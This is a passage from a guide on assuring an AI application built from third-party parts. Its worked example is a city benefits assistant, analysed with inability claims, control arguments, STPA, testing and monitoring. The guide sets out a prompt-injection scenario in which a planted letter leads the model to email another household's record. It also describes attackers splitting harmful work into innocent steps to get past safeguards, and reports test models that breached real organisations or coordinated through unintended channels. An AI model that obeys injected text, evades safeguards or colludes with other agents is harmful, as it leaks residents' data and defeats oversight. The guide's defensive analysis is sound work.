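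People easily overlook differences between harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The two figures came from different harnesses, so the improvement credited to the newer model was partly due to the scaffold.

Code execution also makes a list of tools less informative. In another ARC Prize setup, Astra could run its own programs. It wrote a route finder for a maze game, then added programs for combat and predicting guards' movements. A customer's list would have included one tool, though the model soon had several. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

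These results show that a margin of tens of points can disappear when the test and the application handle memory differently. They don't show that a better harness would raise a score on hacking tasks by 37 points, since memory may help more in puzzle games that last for hundreds of moves than in a short security exercise. An integrator therefore needs evidence about the particular task before relying on a margin.

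### Keeping, retesting or replacing an inability claim

An integrator can decide what to do with an inability claim in six steps:

1. Find the claim for the exact model version and write down the dangerous task, the score, the threshold and the test conditions. If the developer no longer claims inability for this danger, go to step 6.
2. Check whether the harm requires the ability that the developer tested. If the application's own tools make the harm possible without it, go to step 6.
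3. Compare the application's tools, budget and scaffold with those in the test. The budget includes attempts, steps and reasoning effort as well as money. If the test was at least as generous in every respect, keep the claim.
4. If the application goes further in any respect, decide whether the margin covers the difference. Accept a calculation such as the one for retries, or a measured gain for this model on the same proxy tasks. Don't accept a gain measured on some other test.
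5. If the margin doesn't cover it, repeat the developer's test with the application's scaffold, or ask the developer or an independent evaluator to do so. If the score still leaves enough margin, keep the claim for this configuration only.
6. If the retest fails or nobody can run it, drop the inability claim. Assume that the model can do the dangerous task, and argue that safeguards prevent the harm.

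Goemans and colleagues call the argument in step 6 *control*: with its safeguards in place, the system can't cause the harm.

Here is the comparison in step 3 for the city and the invented hacking claim:

| | Developer's test | City's assistant | Was the test at least as generous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Runs code on a practice network | Reads records, sends e-mail, changes bank details, approves payments | Yes, for finding software flaws |
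| Attempts | One per task | No limit, since residents can write again | No |
| Memory | Nothing kept between tasks | Notes on each case, kept between letters | No |
| Other models | None | A classifier that only passes or blocks text | Yes |

The margin covers two fresh attempts, but a resident can send dozens of letters, and the scaffold's notes link those letters. The city could delete the notes and limit how often each household may write, but that would make the assistant much less useful and might deny people a service they are entitled to. A retest would need computer security specialists and access to the developer's private tasks. The developer might agree to run one, but the city would have to ask again after every significant change to the scaffold.

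So the city drops the inability claim and makes a control argument instead. It assumes that a resident's letter could take over the model and that the model is good at finding software flaws. The assistant then has to prevent the model from using that ability. The model can't run code or open network connections, and the scaffold accepts only four kinds of tool call, each with a few fields that it checks. The e-mail tool is the exception because it takes free text, so it sends only to the address on file and removes links and attachments.

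To test this, the city can have a security specialist take the model's place and send the scaffold anything to try to reach the bank-details tool. The result doesn't depend on which model the city uses, so it remains useful when the developer releases a new version. However, the specialist's skill limits the test, and a future model might find a flaw that the specialist missed, so the city should keep the scaffold's checks short enough for someone to review every line.

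## Finding hazards that arise only between components

Even after the city has restricted its tools and rechecked the claims that integration might have changed, an accident can still happen when every component works as specified. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes one on the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The ferries moved the cars while their engines were off, so the devices disabled them as designed, and the cars blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived.

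The Mars Polar Lander is a more serious example. Its software switched off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface because sensors in the legs had signalled a landing. Engineers expected the sensors to give false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had written this into the software's requirements.

According to Leveson and Thomas, analysing components separately and then combining the results is safe only if the components operate independently and behave the same alone as in the system. There also can't be feedback loops between them, and their interactions have to be simple enough to examine in pairs. The city can't count on any of these conditions. Its model and classifier may miss the same requests, the model may refuse less often once it has tools, and each tool result affects the model's next call.

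*Systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), taught in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts look for commands that could lead to harm, then for reasons a person or program might issue them, of which a broken part is only one possibility.

*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) argues for a system-level approach of this kind for AI agents. Safety engineers accept that people in critical systems will make mistakes and design the surrounding system to limit the damage. The paper proposes treating agents the same way, but it is a short position paper and doesn't carry out an analysis.

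### Losses, hazards and who controls what

STPA starts with *losses*, which are outcomes that the people affected want to avoid. Analysts then list *hazards*, which are system states that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. A state counts as a hazard only if the system's designers have some control over it. For a nuclear plant, releasing radioactive material is a hazard, but the wind is not, because the power company can't control it.

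The city can't stop fraudsters from writing letters, so a fraudulent letter isn't a hazard in this sense. "The classifier misses a letter" isn't one either, because it is a possible cause inside one component, and starting from it would make other causes easy to overlook. The city's list is short:

| Hazard | Loss it can lead to |
|---|---|
| H1: Benefits go to an account the resident hasn't confirmed | A resident loses money |
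| H2: Personal data reaches someone with no right to it | A resident loses privacy |
| H3: The city pays a benefit that isn't due | The public loses money |
| H4: A caseworker decides a case on wrong facts or rules | A resident or the public loses money |

Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint. For H2, personal data must reach only people with a right to it.

The next step is to draw the *control structure*, which shows who can give commands to whom and what information comes back.

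| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| City managers, over caseworkers | Procedures, including what staff may upload | Audits, complaints |
| Caseworker, over the model | Questions, approvals | Drafts |
| Model, over the tools (through the scaffold) | Read a record, send an e-mail, change bank details, approve a payment | Tool results |

Drawing the structure can already reveal flaws. Here the caseworker sees the model's drafts but not the e-mails it sends, so cannot notice when an e-mail is wrong.

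Residents don't appear as controllers because they have no authority over the assistant. Their letters are supposed to be information for it to use.

### Unsafe commands

Analysts now take each command and consider four ways it could be unsafe: not giving it, giving it, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. For the model's command to send an e-mail, the city might write:

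| Type | Unsafe command | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The model doesn't send a reminder when a resident's application lacks a document that is due | H4 |
| Given | The model sends an e-mail that contains data about a household other than the recipient's | H2 |
| Wrong time or order | The model sends a decision before the caseworker has approved it | H4 |
| Wrong duration | Not applicable, because sending an e-mail is a single event | None |

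Every entry needs a context, since a command that was unsafe in every context would be left out of the design. The context has to describe the actual situation, such as whose data the message contains. A later step considers what the model's input implied about that situation as a possible cause.

With four tools and four types, the model's part of the table has 16 cells, and each cell can hold several unsafe commands. The city fills in a cell even where it already has a safeguard, because the safeguard might not work.

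### How one letter could expose a household's record

In the last step, the analysts work backwards from an unsafe command to a *loss scenario* that explains what could cause that command. They check whether the controller could fail, follow a bad procedure, receive an unsafe command from another controller, or have an incorrect model of the situation. For security, they also consider how an adversary could cause each of these problems.

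Any text in a language model's input can mislead it. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a model can't reliably judge the importance of instructions by where they came from, because everything is joined into one sequence of text. He coined the term *prompt injection* for this mixing of trusted and untrusted text, and he distinguishes it from *jailbreaking*, in which someone directly tricks a model into saying something it should refuse to say.

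Suppose a fraudster with his own benefits case writes the city a letter about earned income. One paragraph tells the assistant to send the details of other households to his case. A caseworker finds the letter a useful example, overlooks the rule about uploads, and adds it to the corpus. Weeks later, a colleague asks the assistant whether another household still qualifies for housing support.

1. The classifier checks the colleague's question, which is harmless, and passes it.
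2. The search returns several paragraphs on earned income, including the fraudster's.
3. The model reads the household's case record, which it needs to answer the question.
4. The model treats the fraudster's paragraph as an instruction and calls the e-mail tool with his case number and a summary of the record.
5. The tool sends the message to the address on file for that case, which is his.
6. The model drafts a correct answer, and the colleague notices nothing unusual.

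In the previous section, the e-mail tool could send only to addresses on file. That restriction worked here, but it didn't prevent the leak because the fraudster has an address on file too.

| Component | Claim | In this scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Complies with at most 4% of harmful requests in chat | Still true of that test; nobody typed a harmful request |
| Adapter | Comes from the training run and data on record | True |
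| Classifier | Misses at most 5% of harmful English texts | True; it never saw the letter |
| Corpus | At least 98% of statements match the published rules | True; one letter hardly changes the share |
| Payment tool | Pays the stated amount once, to the account on file | True; the model didn't use it |
| E-mail tool (the city's own) | Sends only to the address on file | True |

Every signature also verifies. What failed was an assumption the city had marked as discharged, that no outsider's text enters the corpus.

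The scaffold's credentials were valid too. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a credential may allow access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. It advises security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for. In the scenario, nothing connected the e-mail to the colleague's question.

STPA also looks for cases in which a correct command still produces a wrong result. The model might send a household its own decision, but the address on file belongs to a former partner who has moved out. No attacker is involved, and the city needs a different remedy, which is to ask residents to confirm their addresses.

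### Restricting what one session can combine

Reversing the unsafe command gives the constraint that the model must not send an e-mail containing data about a household other than the recipient's. The city can't rely on the model to meet this constraint, because the letter has just caused it to do the opposite.

It could add a classifier that looks for hidden instructions. Willison is sceptical of products that claim to catch 95% of such attacks, because attackers keep trying and, by the standards of web security, 95% is too low.

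Willison's alternative is to prevent a combination. Data theft of this kind needs access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. He advises people who combine tools themselves never to combine all three. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

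- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check. Meta's last property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things, so it covers a case where a letter makes the model change a resident's bank details, even if no data leaves the city.

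The city has three ways to follow the rule, and each gives up something. Without residents' letters, the assistant can't process applications. Without case records, it can't say whether a household qualifies. The cheapest choice is to restrict its actions, which matches Willison's view that the outbound channel is generally the easiest of the three to remove. The constraint becomes:

*If a session's input contains both a case record and any text from outside the staff, the scaffold holds every e-mail, payment and change of bank details until a caseworker approves it.*

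To apply this, the scaffold needs a record of who wrote each passage in the corpus. Meta's rule covers one session, but the city's scaffold also keeps notes on each case between letters. If the model copies the fraudster's paragraph into a note, it could receive that paragraph in a later session as the city's own text. Notes from any session that included outside text should therefore count as outside text.

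### What the constraint costs

If the assistant sends 400 e-mails a day and a caseworker needs a minute to check each one, the checks take almost seven hours of staff time a day. They may also be unreliable. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reports a study by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary request for permission. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. If caseworkers refused malicious e-mails at the same rate, about 86 of every 100 would still go out.

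Anthropic's automatic checker would have blocked 89% of the same commands. In a separate test by an outside company, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running with the checker. The attempts came from only 72 scenarios, so they may count as little more than 72 independent cases, in which case the true success rate could be as high as about 4%. Willison wants more independent confirmation. Anthropic sells the product, and none of this evidence concerned benefits casework.

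A fixed check could replace most of the approvals. The scaffold could tie each session to one case, so that the model can read only that household's record and write only to that household. The fraudster's paragraph would then have no effect on where the data goes, whatever the model does with it. If 5% of e-mails involve more than one case, caseworkers would have to approve 20 a day instead of 400, and they might read those more carefully. Payments and changes of bank details would still need approval. The assistant would also need approval to compare two households in one session.

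Software companies face the same trade-off. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering ChatGPT users a Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing network requests that could carry private data. According to Willison, OpenAI's security chief said the mode reduces what the product can do and isn't meant for everyone. The mode also doesn't stop injected text from affecting ChatGPT's answers.

The city's constraint has that gap too, because a letter could still distort the draft that a caseworker reads (hazard H4). Meta says that its rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's response, ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

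### Acceptable steps that break a policy together

The letter scenario needs an attacker who plants text, but an ordinary request from an authorised employee can also lead to a policy violation. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, describes an employee who asks for live customer account figures that the board can view on personal devices. A planning model splits the job into retrieving the records, reformatting them and publishing them to an outside dashboard. Each step looks like routine office work, but together they put personal data on an external service without the data protection agreement that company policy requires.

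Ahad and colleagues ran 14 such requests through a simulated system of agents. The two classifiers that could block a step allowed every step in all 14. Ten of the resulting plans counted as confirmed policy violations.

The paper recommends checking the whole plan before any agent starts work, and reports that its plan-level checks caught all ten confirmed violations. But a plan counted as a confirmed violation only if the language model that judges whole plans had rejected it, so the judge was bound to catch all ten. The paper's simple rules about where data may flow are better evidence because they weren't used to define a confirmed violation. They flagged nine of the ten and none of eight harmless plans, although eight plans are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 30%.

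Ahad and colleagues also claim that no better step-by-step classifier could close the gap, but their experiment shows only that the classifiers they tested missed the problem. When they asked a language model to look for violations within single steps, it found one in each of the 14 plans. They concede that none of the cases was invisible at that level, so a better classifier might catch them.

Attackers have used the same pattern outside the laboratory. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a hacking group that divided an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents, which got the work past the safeguards. Anthropic disclosed the case in November 2025.

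Suppose the city's e-mail tool is also allowed to write to partner charities. A caseworker asks the assistant to send one of these charities a monthly list of households waiting for housing support. The assistant is allowed to read the records, make a table and write to the charity, but no agreement allows the city to share those residents' data with the charity.

STPA can find this hazard because the analysts describe the context of each command. E-mailing a charity becomes unsafe when the e-mail contains personal data that no agreement covers. Under the matching constraint, once a session has read a case record, the scaffold labels everything the model writes afterwards as personal data, and the e-mail tool blocks labelled text from being sent to a charity unless the city has an agreement on file.

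The label has to stay on the data through reformatting, so it can't depend on recognising names or case numbers in the final table. This makes the rule overcautious, because even a simple count of waiting households would carry the label, and a caseworker would have to release it.

### When the test environment isn't isolated

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions among the causes that the method can help analysts anticipate. In 2026, several AI companies found that their own safety tests had wrongly assumed that the test environment had no connection to real systems.

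In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Meta and Google also disclosed cases of models reaching real organisations during misconfigured tests.

Two further cases in Anderson's account show that test runs must also be isolated from each other. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work independently in a cybersecurity evaluation but exchanged messages through an unintended channel and attacked Hugging Face together. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs. OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring and used models with weakened refusals, so its case is a poor guide to how often agents would do this in ordinary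 use.

An STPA of a safety test would include the testers as controllers. Their command to start a run is unsafe whenever the environment has a route to a real system. They might still give the command because they believe the environment is isolated and receive no feedback to the contrary.

The contract for any attested test result should also state the assumption. For example, the base model's hypothetical 12% score on hacking tasks came from a model working alone. Agents in the OpenAI case used findings that others had shared, and Anderson thinks they might have failed without that help. A score for an agent working alone therefore isn't an upper bound on what a group can do.

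Before the city first runs its own tests with the recording copies of its tools, a tester should try to email an outside address from the test environment and confirm that nothing arrives. The test records should describe invented households so that a setup mistake doesn't expose real people.

### What the analysis can miss

Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe command provably complete. The claim covers only the types, so analysts may still miss a command, or a context in which a command is unsafe. The city can show that it considered all 16 cells for its model, but it can't show that the cell for sending e-mails contains every dangerous kind of e-mail.

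The control structure also includes only the connections its authors know about. OpenAI's agents communicated through an unintended channel, so a diagram of the intended design wouldn't have included it. Leveson and Thomas add that control structures don't usually capture physical relationships, such as how a fire spreads between neighbouring parts. Two of the city's programs that share a server might likewise affect each other without exchanging commands.

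STPA doesn't estimate probabilities either. It assumes worst-case conditions, so the city can't use it to find out whether one planted letter in ten would work or one in ten thousand. STPA gives the city constraints to build in and scenarios to test, but the city needs measurements for any rate in its safety case.

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, along with many others, and cost less. They developed and teach the method, and their handbook doesn't give the studies behind this claim, so the claim doesn't justify treating a finished analysis as complete.

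Reviewers can use the analysis's own rules to check it for gaps. Every unsafe command should lead to a listed hazard, and one that doesn't may mean the analysts forgot a hazard. Every "not applicable" entry needs a reason, and every controller needs the feedback its job requires. The city could also have a second team analyse the same design without seeing the first team's results. If the second team finds many new scenarios, both lists are probably still incomplete. Finding few is only modest reassurance, because two teams working from the same diagram will both overlook any connection missing from it.

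## Testing the assembled application and watching it in use

The city worked out its hazards and constraints from a diagram. It has to run the assembled assistant to learn whether the assistant obeys those constraints and whether it has connections missing from the diagram. The city connects the recording copies of its tools, fills the case database with invented households, asks testers to play the caseworkers, and runs four kinds of test.

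| Test | Open assumption or hazard it addresses | Result that stops release |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks, harmful and harmless | The base model has no tools; the suppliers' guides to harm omit misdirected payments | Any forbidden action; 7 or more harmful texts from 74 harmful requests; under 95% of harmless tasks done correctly |
| One component disabled or failing | Several safeguards may fail together | The assistant acts while a required check is down |
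| Each interface | The payment tool's caller has checked that the payment is due; no outsider's text enters the corpus | Any breach of a rule that the scaffold or a tool enforces |
| Red-teaming of the whole | The attacker tries once and doesn't know about the classifier | Any way to move money, change an account or obtain another household's record |

### Whole tasks

*Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It treats the application as a black box for this kind of test and recommends testing once all the safeguards are in place.

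Each test case needs a starting state, a request and a list of acceptable end states. In one case, a letter asks the city to pay a household's benefits into a new account, and nobody has phoned the resident to confirm. The assistant should ask for confirmation. The tester checks the recorded tool calls as well as the reply, because the assistant might change the account and then write that it can't. A matching harmless case uses the same letter but includes a record of a phone call in which the resident confirmed the request, so the assistant should make the change.

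The model's output varies from run to run, so the city runs each case three times. IMDA advises looking at the worst score across runs as well as the average. The city counts a case as failed if any of the three runs produces a wrong payment.

IMDA also warns that an application with 99% accuracy can pass its threshold even when the 1% of cases it gets wrong are dangerous. The city therefore tolerates some harmful text but no forbidden actions. Even so, 200 independent tasks without a forbidden action only support an upper limit of about 1.5% on the rate of such actions, so the payment tool's own checks still matter.

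### Switching components off

IMDA suggests comparing the application with and without a component to see what the component contributes. Suppose the city runs 400 tasks that try to obtain a wrongful payment, with these invented results:

| Configuration | Wrongful payments |
|---|---|
| Everything on | 0 |
| Classifier off | 8 |
| Caseworker approval off | 7 |
| Both off | 58 |

Two safeguards together stop 58 wrongful payments, and either one alone would stop 43 of those. Switching off one at a time makes each look almost unnecessary, because the other still stops most of these payments. The city should therefore also switch off safeguards in pairs. Standalone scores can't replace this test because, as Yang found, they don't predict how much a safeguard adds to the others.

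A component can also fail without anyone switching it off. The tester makes the classifier time out and checks that the scaffold holds the text instead of passing it on unchecked. Then the tester lets the payment tool pay but blocks its confirmation. The scaffold may treat the payment as failed and send a new request, paying the resident twice. The tool has still met its contract, which is to pay the stated amount once per request. To prevent double payments, the scaffold can give each payment a number and the tool can ignore numbers it has already processed.

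### Testing each interface

A correct final answer can hide a fault on the way. In IMDA's example, an application answers correctly although its search retrieved irrelevant documents. The city therefore records what passes between components and writes tests for each contract:

- A harmful instruction runs across the point where the scaffold splits a long letter.
- A caseworker's approval for one household arrives with a payment for another.
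- The model copies a resident's paragraph into a case note, and the scaffold has to keep labelling it as outside text.
- The model writes "1.500", which means fifteen hundred in much of Europe, and the payment tool pays 1.50 euros.

In the last case, the scaffold passed on a number, as the contract requires, but the two sides interpreted it differently. One breach is enough to stop release, because the scaffold is ordinary software and the same input will usually cause the same breach again.

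### Red-teaming the whole

In *red-teaming*, people or programs try to make a system misbehave, adapting their attempts to what they find. Two of the city's open assumptions concern attackers, so the city gives its testers a description of the classifier and lets them keep trying for two weeks.

IMDA describes a three-step test for instructions hidden in documents. The tester lists every source the application reads, plants harmless-looking documents containing hidden instructions, and then makes ordinary requests that cause the application to read those documents. The application should treat the instructions as data. The city would plant the fraudster's letter in a copy of the corpus and ask about another household.

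IMDA lists separate measures for how often attacks succeed and how well the application does its job during an attack. The second measure would show whether an assistant resisted attacks only by ignoring every letter.

If the testers find nothing, the city should record their skills, time and access to the system. The result covers attackers with similar resources and doesn't give a failure rate.

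### What organisations found when they tested applications

The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes the Global AI Assurance Pilot, one of the broader trials of this approach. The foundation, a non-profit, launched the pilot in February 2025 with its parent, Singapore's IMDA. The pilot matched 17 organisations that deploy generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation required that each application be live or intended to go live, and that an outside party test the application and not just its model.

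Twelve of the 17 applications served internal users, and twelve had a human in the loop. The testers mostly wrote test cases for the particular use. They rarely used off-the-shelf test sets, except to check the content of public-facing applications. The foundation concluded that testing only final outputs may not be enough, and that checking intermediate steps is necessary for agents.

IMDA reports that CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspected scams on WhatsApp, was tested with 300 prompts from one public test set, 100 from another, and 386 that people wrote for it. IMDA considers the tailored tests essential for finding weaknesses specific to the service. Fourtitude, which builds customer-service chatbots, supplied 68 sensitive questions, from which its tester generated 680 adversarial prompts and applied ten attack techniques. Because the 680 prompts came from only 68 questions,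 they provide much less evidence than 680 independent cases would.

In both examples, IMDA gives the number of prompts but not how many attacks succeeded, so an integrator can copy the test designs but can't compare its own failure rate with the rates in the examples.

IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one. That is enough to find common faults, but 50 prompts without a failure only support an upper limit of about 6% on the failure rate. A footnote incorrectly states that roughly 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. With 10,000 independent prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure at that rate is about 63%, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts.

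The pilot led to the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which has run since July 2025 according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) covers agents for financial accounting and hiring. The Starter Kit leaves methods for testing agents to future editions, so the city needs other guidance for testing its tools.

SG AISI and KR AISI (2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, tested whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as employee onboarding. Their five categories of risk included failing to recognise that a password is sensitive and failing to distinguish internal from external audiences. The institutes agreed on the main features of the scaffold and the scoring, then built two test environments independently to see whether the environment affected the findings. The city could run the same check on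 a small scale by having a second team rebuild some of its cases.

UK AISI describes a joint test of agents in several languages. The agents passed about 40% of the English cases, and the highest pass rate in any language was about 57%, achieved by one of the models. These rates were lower than in earlier joint tests of conversation. The figures are only indicative, because the test set was small and pass-or-fail scoring didn't separate unsafe behaviour from lack of ability.

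*AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), describes the case closest to the city's. Over about four months, Google and several Singapore agencies tried out agents that operate a computer, including one that helps people apply for social assistance. The most prominent cybersecurity risk was instructions hidden in content that the agent reads.

### Binding results to a configuration

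Test results apply to the configuration that the city tested. The city therefore writes a list of everything that could change them:

- digests of the base model, adapter and classifier files in use
- the exact system prompt and tool descriptions
- the classifier's blocking threshold and the model's sampling settings
- each tool's permissions and limits
- a snapshot of the corpus and the number of passages the search returns
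- the version of the scaffold's code

The digest of this list serves as a short label for the configuration and is recorded on every test result. When the assistant starts, a program rebuilds the list and connects the tools only if the city has approved the resulting label. The program has to read permissions from the live systems because someone could widen an account's access without changing any file.

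The city should also record the test cases and the version of any model that judged the answers. The version is harder to determine when the model runs on its developer's servers.

In Yang's study, one judge was supposed to be Claude Opus 5, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches of cases Yang sent. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the substitution was a field that names the model behind each response.

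Before collecting the data, Yang had decided to base the main analysis on batches from whichever version answered most often, assuming that the version would rarely change. That would have left only 279 of the 560 harmful actions, so Yang kept all the batches in the main analysis and reported the smaller set separately.

The substitutions were also uneven. The older model judged 79% of the harmful actions in the set the rules weren't written for, but only 32% in the set used to tune them, so comparing the sets would partly have meant comparing two models. The main finding about rules and judges held for both versions, though Yang could check this only because of the log.

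A model's name may not identify its version. Yang requested "deepseek-chat" 1,638 times, and "deepseek-v4-flash" answered every time. Knowing the version isn't enough to predict a model's behavior either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 6 of 379 harmless actions in one collection and 76 in another. The operator had recorded the same version for both, but the batches and instructions differed.

The city should therefore log which model version answered each call and rerun any case that the wrong version answered. Dropping those cases instead could remove most cases of one type.

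### Turning assumptions into monitors

After release, residents may write in ways that the tests didn't cover. The city can watch for this by turning each contract assumption into a measurement with a limit and a planned response.

Suppose the classifier's vendor replaces its English-only contract. The new one promises a miss rate of at most 5% as long as at most 5% of requests are in other languages. In the vendor's tests, the classifier missed 4% of harmful texts in English and 24% in other languages. If the harmful texts have the same mix of languages as the requests, the overall miss rate is

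0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 24% = 5%

Each week, staff check the language of 1,000 randomly chosen requests. One week, 80 of them (8%) are not in English. If the true share were 5%, a count that high would occur less than once in 10,000 samples, so the assumption no longer holds. At 8%, the miss rate rises to 5.6%. The city can't rely on the vendor's 5%, so it sends requests in other languages straight to caseworkers until the vendor has tested a more typical mix.

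Smaller excesses need more care. A count of 38 or fewer supports the assumption at 95% confidence. The city could treat a count of 65 or more as a breach, which would cause about one false alarm a year if the true share stayed at exactly 5%. A count from 39 to 64 calls for a larger sample.

The monitor measures ordinary requests, but an attacker can choose which language to write in. IMDA (2026) observed in a red-teaming challenge that guardrails may be easier to bypass in languages with less training data. For an attacker who always writes in such a language, the miss rate would be 24% or more, whatever the weekly sample shows.

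Software can check many other assumptions on every event, without sampling:

| Assumption | Monitor | Breach | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outsider's text enters the corpus | Author of each passage | One passage from outside the staff | Remove it and review the sessions that retrieved it |
| An attacker tries once | Refused or blocked requests per case | More than three in a day | Send that case's letters to a caseworker |
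| The payment tool's caller has checked that the payment is due | Daily match of payments and approvals | One payment without an approval | Disconnect the payment tool |
| The classifier is working | A known harmful text every hour | The text gets through | Hold all requests |
| The configuration is the tested one | Label at start-up; model named in each response | Any mismatch | Disconnect the tools and rerun the affected tests |

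### Recheck triggers and partial retests

A breach is one kind of trigger for a recheck. The city decides in advance which tests each trigger requires, so nobody has to judge under pressure whether a change is small.

| Trigger | Tests required |
|---|---|
| New base model or adapter | All whole tasks; classifier on new drafts; red-teaming |
| New system prompt | All whole tasks |
| New tool or wider permission | Hazard analysis of the new combinations; new tasks for the tool and all the old ones; its interfaces; its failures; red-teaming |
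| New scaffold code | All interfaces; component failures; all whole tasks |
| Corpus change on the same subject | Accuracy of the changed passages; tasks that retrieve them |
| Corpus change with a new subject or source | The same, plus harmful requests on that subject and planted instructions |
| New classifier threshold | Miss and false alarm rates from stored scores; whole tasks for requests that now get through |
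| Incident | A reproduction of the incident and variations on it; after the repair, every test of the broken constraint |
| Breach of a monitored assumption | The affected component's test on the new kind of input |
| Six months without a change | A random selection of old tasks; current attack methods |

IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after a significant change, such as a new model or integration. The city needs to do this because showing a model a new tool can weaken refusals unrelated to that tool. But the old tests can't cover harm that only the new tool makes possible.

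Full retests are expensive. Suppose the city has 600 tasks and runs each three times. If a program can score 90% of the 1,800 results, staff need 15 hours to score the rest at five minutes each. Two specialists who attack the system for two weeks add 20 working days. One participant in Singapore's pilot complained about the cost and complexity of testing, particularly for organisations without deep expertise or large security budgets (AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*). The city can save money by testing several changes together, but if the test fails, staff have to find out which change was responsible.

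A partial retest is justified when the city can show that a change doesn't affect the results it wants to keep. Suppose the city raises the classifier's blocking threshold to reduce false alarms on incoming requests. It has stored the classifier's score for each of the 600 tasks, and the new threshold lets through 12 requests that the old one blocked. Only those 12 need to run through the rest of the assistant. The other 588 get the same verdict as before, and because the classifier only passes or blocks text, the model receives the same input.

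The city can't argue this way about the system prompt, because even a one-word change alters the input for every answer. IMDA recommends rerunning the full test set because fixing one kind of failure may cause another. A quick run of 50 tasks could reveal an obvious problem but wouldn't justify keeping the old results.

When the city can't wait for all the tests, for instance because it has to repair a security flaw the same day, it can test only the repair and release it with the e-mail, bank-details and payment tools disconnected. Caseworkers would do those tools' tasks by hand until the remaining tests are complete.

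## Writing the system-level argument and automating its checks

The city now has contracts, safeguards, a list of hazards, and test results for one configuration. It still has to explain why all this makes the assistant safe enough to use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of element in a safety case: claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports a claim.

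The argument is the easiest of these to leave out. The classifier's 5% miss rate is a claim and the vendor's test log is evidence for it, but a reader can't tell from either one why a resident's benefits are safe from a fraudster.

### What a whole-system case has to contain

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, starts with the whole system in its setting. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case covers safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity. An integrated case connects the social, ethical and technical parts so that a reader can trace each claim and see who is accountable for it. A grounded case follows established safety practice, for example by putting more effort into larger risks.

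The city requires a caseworker to phone a resident before the assistant pays into a new account. This rule prevents theft, but a deaf resident or one without a phone might wait weeks for money. To make a balanced case, the city would have to justify that delay or offer another way to confirm the account, such as a visit to an office.

Component evidence enters near the bottom of the BIG Argument. The ethical argument rests on an argument that the whole system is safe, which rests on an argument about the AI model. The system's hazards determine what the model has to do, and the evidence about the model has to show that it does it.

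That order suits a model trained for one job. But the developer of the city's base model finished it before the city had identified any hazards, and tested it on harmful requests in chat, not on payments to unconfirmed accounts. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) extend the BIG Argument to integrators in the city's position, who put closed general-purpose models into safety-critical systems. They warn that the development of such models can be too complex for assurance methods designed around one specific context.

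Lee and colleagues similarly conclude, from a review of 112 studies, that nobody can assess a model's safety properties apart from the prompts, retrieval, tools and working practices around it. An integrator should therefore state the conditions under which each claim holds, as the city's contracts do. Lee and colleagues also point out that a supplier may update a hosted model outside the integrator's control, so the case needs a way to renew its evidence.

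One of their reusable patterns applies to judgements that have no reliable answer key. The integrator argues that the new system adds no unacceptable risk compared with what people use already. The city could do this for hazard H4, in which a caseworker decides a case on wrong facts or rules. Suppose senior staff find errors in 18 of 300 decisions made without the assistant (6%) and 12 of 300 made with it (4%). With samples this small, the city can only say with 95% confidence that the assistant raises the error rate by no more than about 1 percentage point.

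Lee and colleagues criticise comparisons that lack an explicit threshold, so the city should decide before the review how large an increase it would accept. The average can still hide a pattern, because the assistant might apply the same wrong rule to every self-employed resident, whereas mistakes vary between caseworkers.

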